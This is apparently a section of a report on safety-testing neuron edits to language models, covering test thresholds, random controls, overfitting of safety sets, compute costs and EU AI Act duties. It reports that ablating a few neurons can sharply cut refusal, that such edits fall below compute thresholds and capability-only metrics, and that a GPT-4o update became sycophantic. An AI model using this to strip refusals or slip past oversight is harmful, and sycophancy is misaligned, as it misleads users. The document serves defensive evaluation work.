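The team should set its thresholds before it sees any results. Otherwise, it will be tempted to set them just above whatever it found. For example, it might allow harmful compliance to rise by at most two percentage points and false refusals by at most five, and require the upper end of each confidence interval to stay below its limit.

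The final test must use prompts that were not used in the search, and the team should test only the edit it intends to release. Otherwise the winner's curse can inflate safety scores too. Suppose there are ten candidate edits, each with a true harmful-compliance rate of 2%. Each candidate has a 13% chance of passing all 100 prompts in a test. If the candidates fail independently, there is a 76% chance that at least one of them passes all 100. If the final edit fails and the team revises it, the next version needs new prompts for the same reason.

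Random edits of the same size in the same layers show how much of a safety loss comes from the choice of neurons. For each kind of harm, Eswar and colleagues compared their edit of Llama-3.1-8B with three random edits that deleted the same number of rows in each layer. Their edit for hate speech raised the refusal rate for hateful requests from 49% to 81%. The random edits lowered the rate to 27% on average, although they deleted only about 2% of the rows, so deleting rows at random can be enough to weaken refusal substantially. If a team's accuracy edit and its random controls weaken refusal equally, editing the same number of different neurons may not help, but a smaller edit might.

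Each measure should be reported separately, because a combined score can hide a loss in one behaviour behind a gain in another. Separate measures produce more false alarms, however. With seven independent tests at the usual 5% level, a harmless edit has a 30% chance of failing at least one. A stricter level for each test would reduce that risk but would also miss more real losses. Repeating a failed test on new prompts is better, since a false alarm then leads only to some extra testing.

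Finally, a team that combines two edits has to test the result, even if each edit passed separately. Liu and colleagues found that ablating one neuron in Qwen3.5-2B changed the model's answer to one of 16 prompts, ablating another changed two, and ablating both changed five. Two edits that each cause a small, acceptable loss of refusal could similarly cause a large loss together. For the same reason, anyone who later prunes, quantizes or fine-tunes the edited model has to test it again.

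### Overfitting and cost

One objection to including safety in the search is that the resulting edit will merely pass the safety test. This happened with false refusals in Eswar and colleagues' experiment. Their search enforced a 10% limit on false refusals for one collection of harmless requests, but the false-refusal rate on another collection roughly doubled or tripled.

The team should address the objection by using two safety sets, rather than by leaving safety out of the search. Without any limit, the search would not have discouraged false refusals. The team can use the first set to reject bad candidates and save the second for the final test. The second set should come from different sources, because a random split of one benchmark tests only whether the result holds for similar prompts.

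The measured effects of other edits also depended on the source of the test prompts. Liu and colleagues doubled the output of ten neurons in Qwen3-4B to make it correct more false premises. The correction rate rose by 32 points on the 16 prompts they had used to find the neurons, 28 points on 50 new prompts and 14 points on 200 prompts from TruthfulQA. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, ablating 48 neurons in the smallest model lowered its refusal rate by 33% on withheld prompts from the original collection and by 21% on prompts from a different collection.

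Computing time is a weaker objection to testing small models. Eswar and colleagues produced and evaluated 70 edited models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, in about six days on a single data-centre GPU. That is about two hours per model, including the search.

A team with enough compute to search for an edit that raises benchmark scores usually has enough to test its safety. Running seven tests of 300 prompts each on both the original and the edited model takes 4,200 replies, or about 2 million tokens at 500 tokens per reply. By comparison, the unedited Qwen3.5-0.8B, which tends to loop, wrote about 15 million tokens in a single run through MATH-500.

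Tests that involve tool use, long conversations or human checking cost more. A team can save money by running a short screen of perhaps 50 unsafe and 50 harmless prompts on each promising candidate, and the full test plan only on the final one. Forecasts of side effects can help the team decide which candidates to screen first.

### Who has to test

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale risk from the most capable models). The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training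 the original model.

Almost no neuron edit comes close to the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* associates a training compute of $10^{23}$ operations with a model of about one billion parameters. The threshold is a third of that compute, or $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Running such a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a team would have to process about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, even if all the computing in its search counted as training. Fifty runs of 500 answers, each 32,768 tokens long, would total about 0.8 billion tokens, or 1/20,000 of that number.

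The Commission based this criterion on the expectation that a large amount of compute will produce a significant change. Neuron edits don't fit that expectation, because changing a few dozen neurons can alter a model's behaviour considerably with almost no compute. An edit that removed refusal from one of the most capable models could arguably change its systemic risk and so meet the underlying test. But according to the FAQ, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically above the one-third threshold. The FAQ also states that the guidelines aren't legally binding, that each case needs its own assessment and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

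Even a modifier who becomes a provider may not have to run safety tests. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models mainly have to supply documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Only providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

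The rules are stricter for a company that edits its own model. The Commission treats all later development by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, and a provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout. This duty has no compute threshold, so it covers a one-neuron edit. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

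Using an edited model can also create duties. The Act has separate rules for AI systems, the products people build around models. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that modifying a system or using it in a new context can trigger new requirements, for example when someone repurposes it for a high-risk area.

A test based on behaviour would cover weight edits better than one based on compute. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose such a test in an external study for the Commission's research centre. They list pruning among the changes that affect behaviour. Their preferred measure adds up the differences between the capability scores of the original model, $C_o$, and the altered one, $C_a$:

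$$d(C_o, C_a) = \sum_i \lvert C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}\rvert.$$

An edit that removed refusal but left every capability unchanged would have a distance of zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of propensities but leave the details to future work. They also classify activation steering as a technique that doesn't modify the model, so adding a vector while the model runs wouldn't count as a modification, but writing the same vector into the weights would.

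Safety testing is voluntary for most people who edit open models. The case for testing before release is strongest when they publish the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour and that nobody can reliably recall a published model. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people download more than 3 million times a month.
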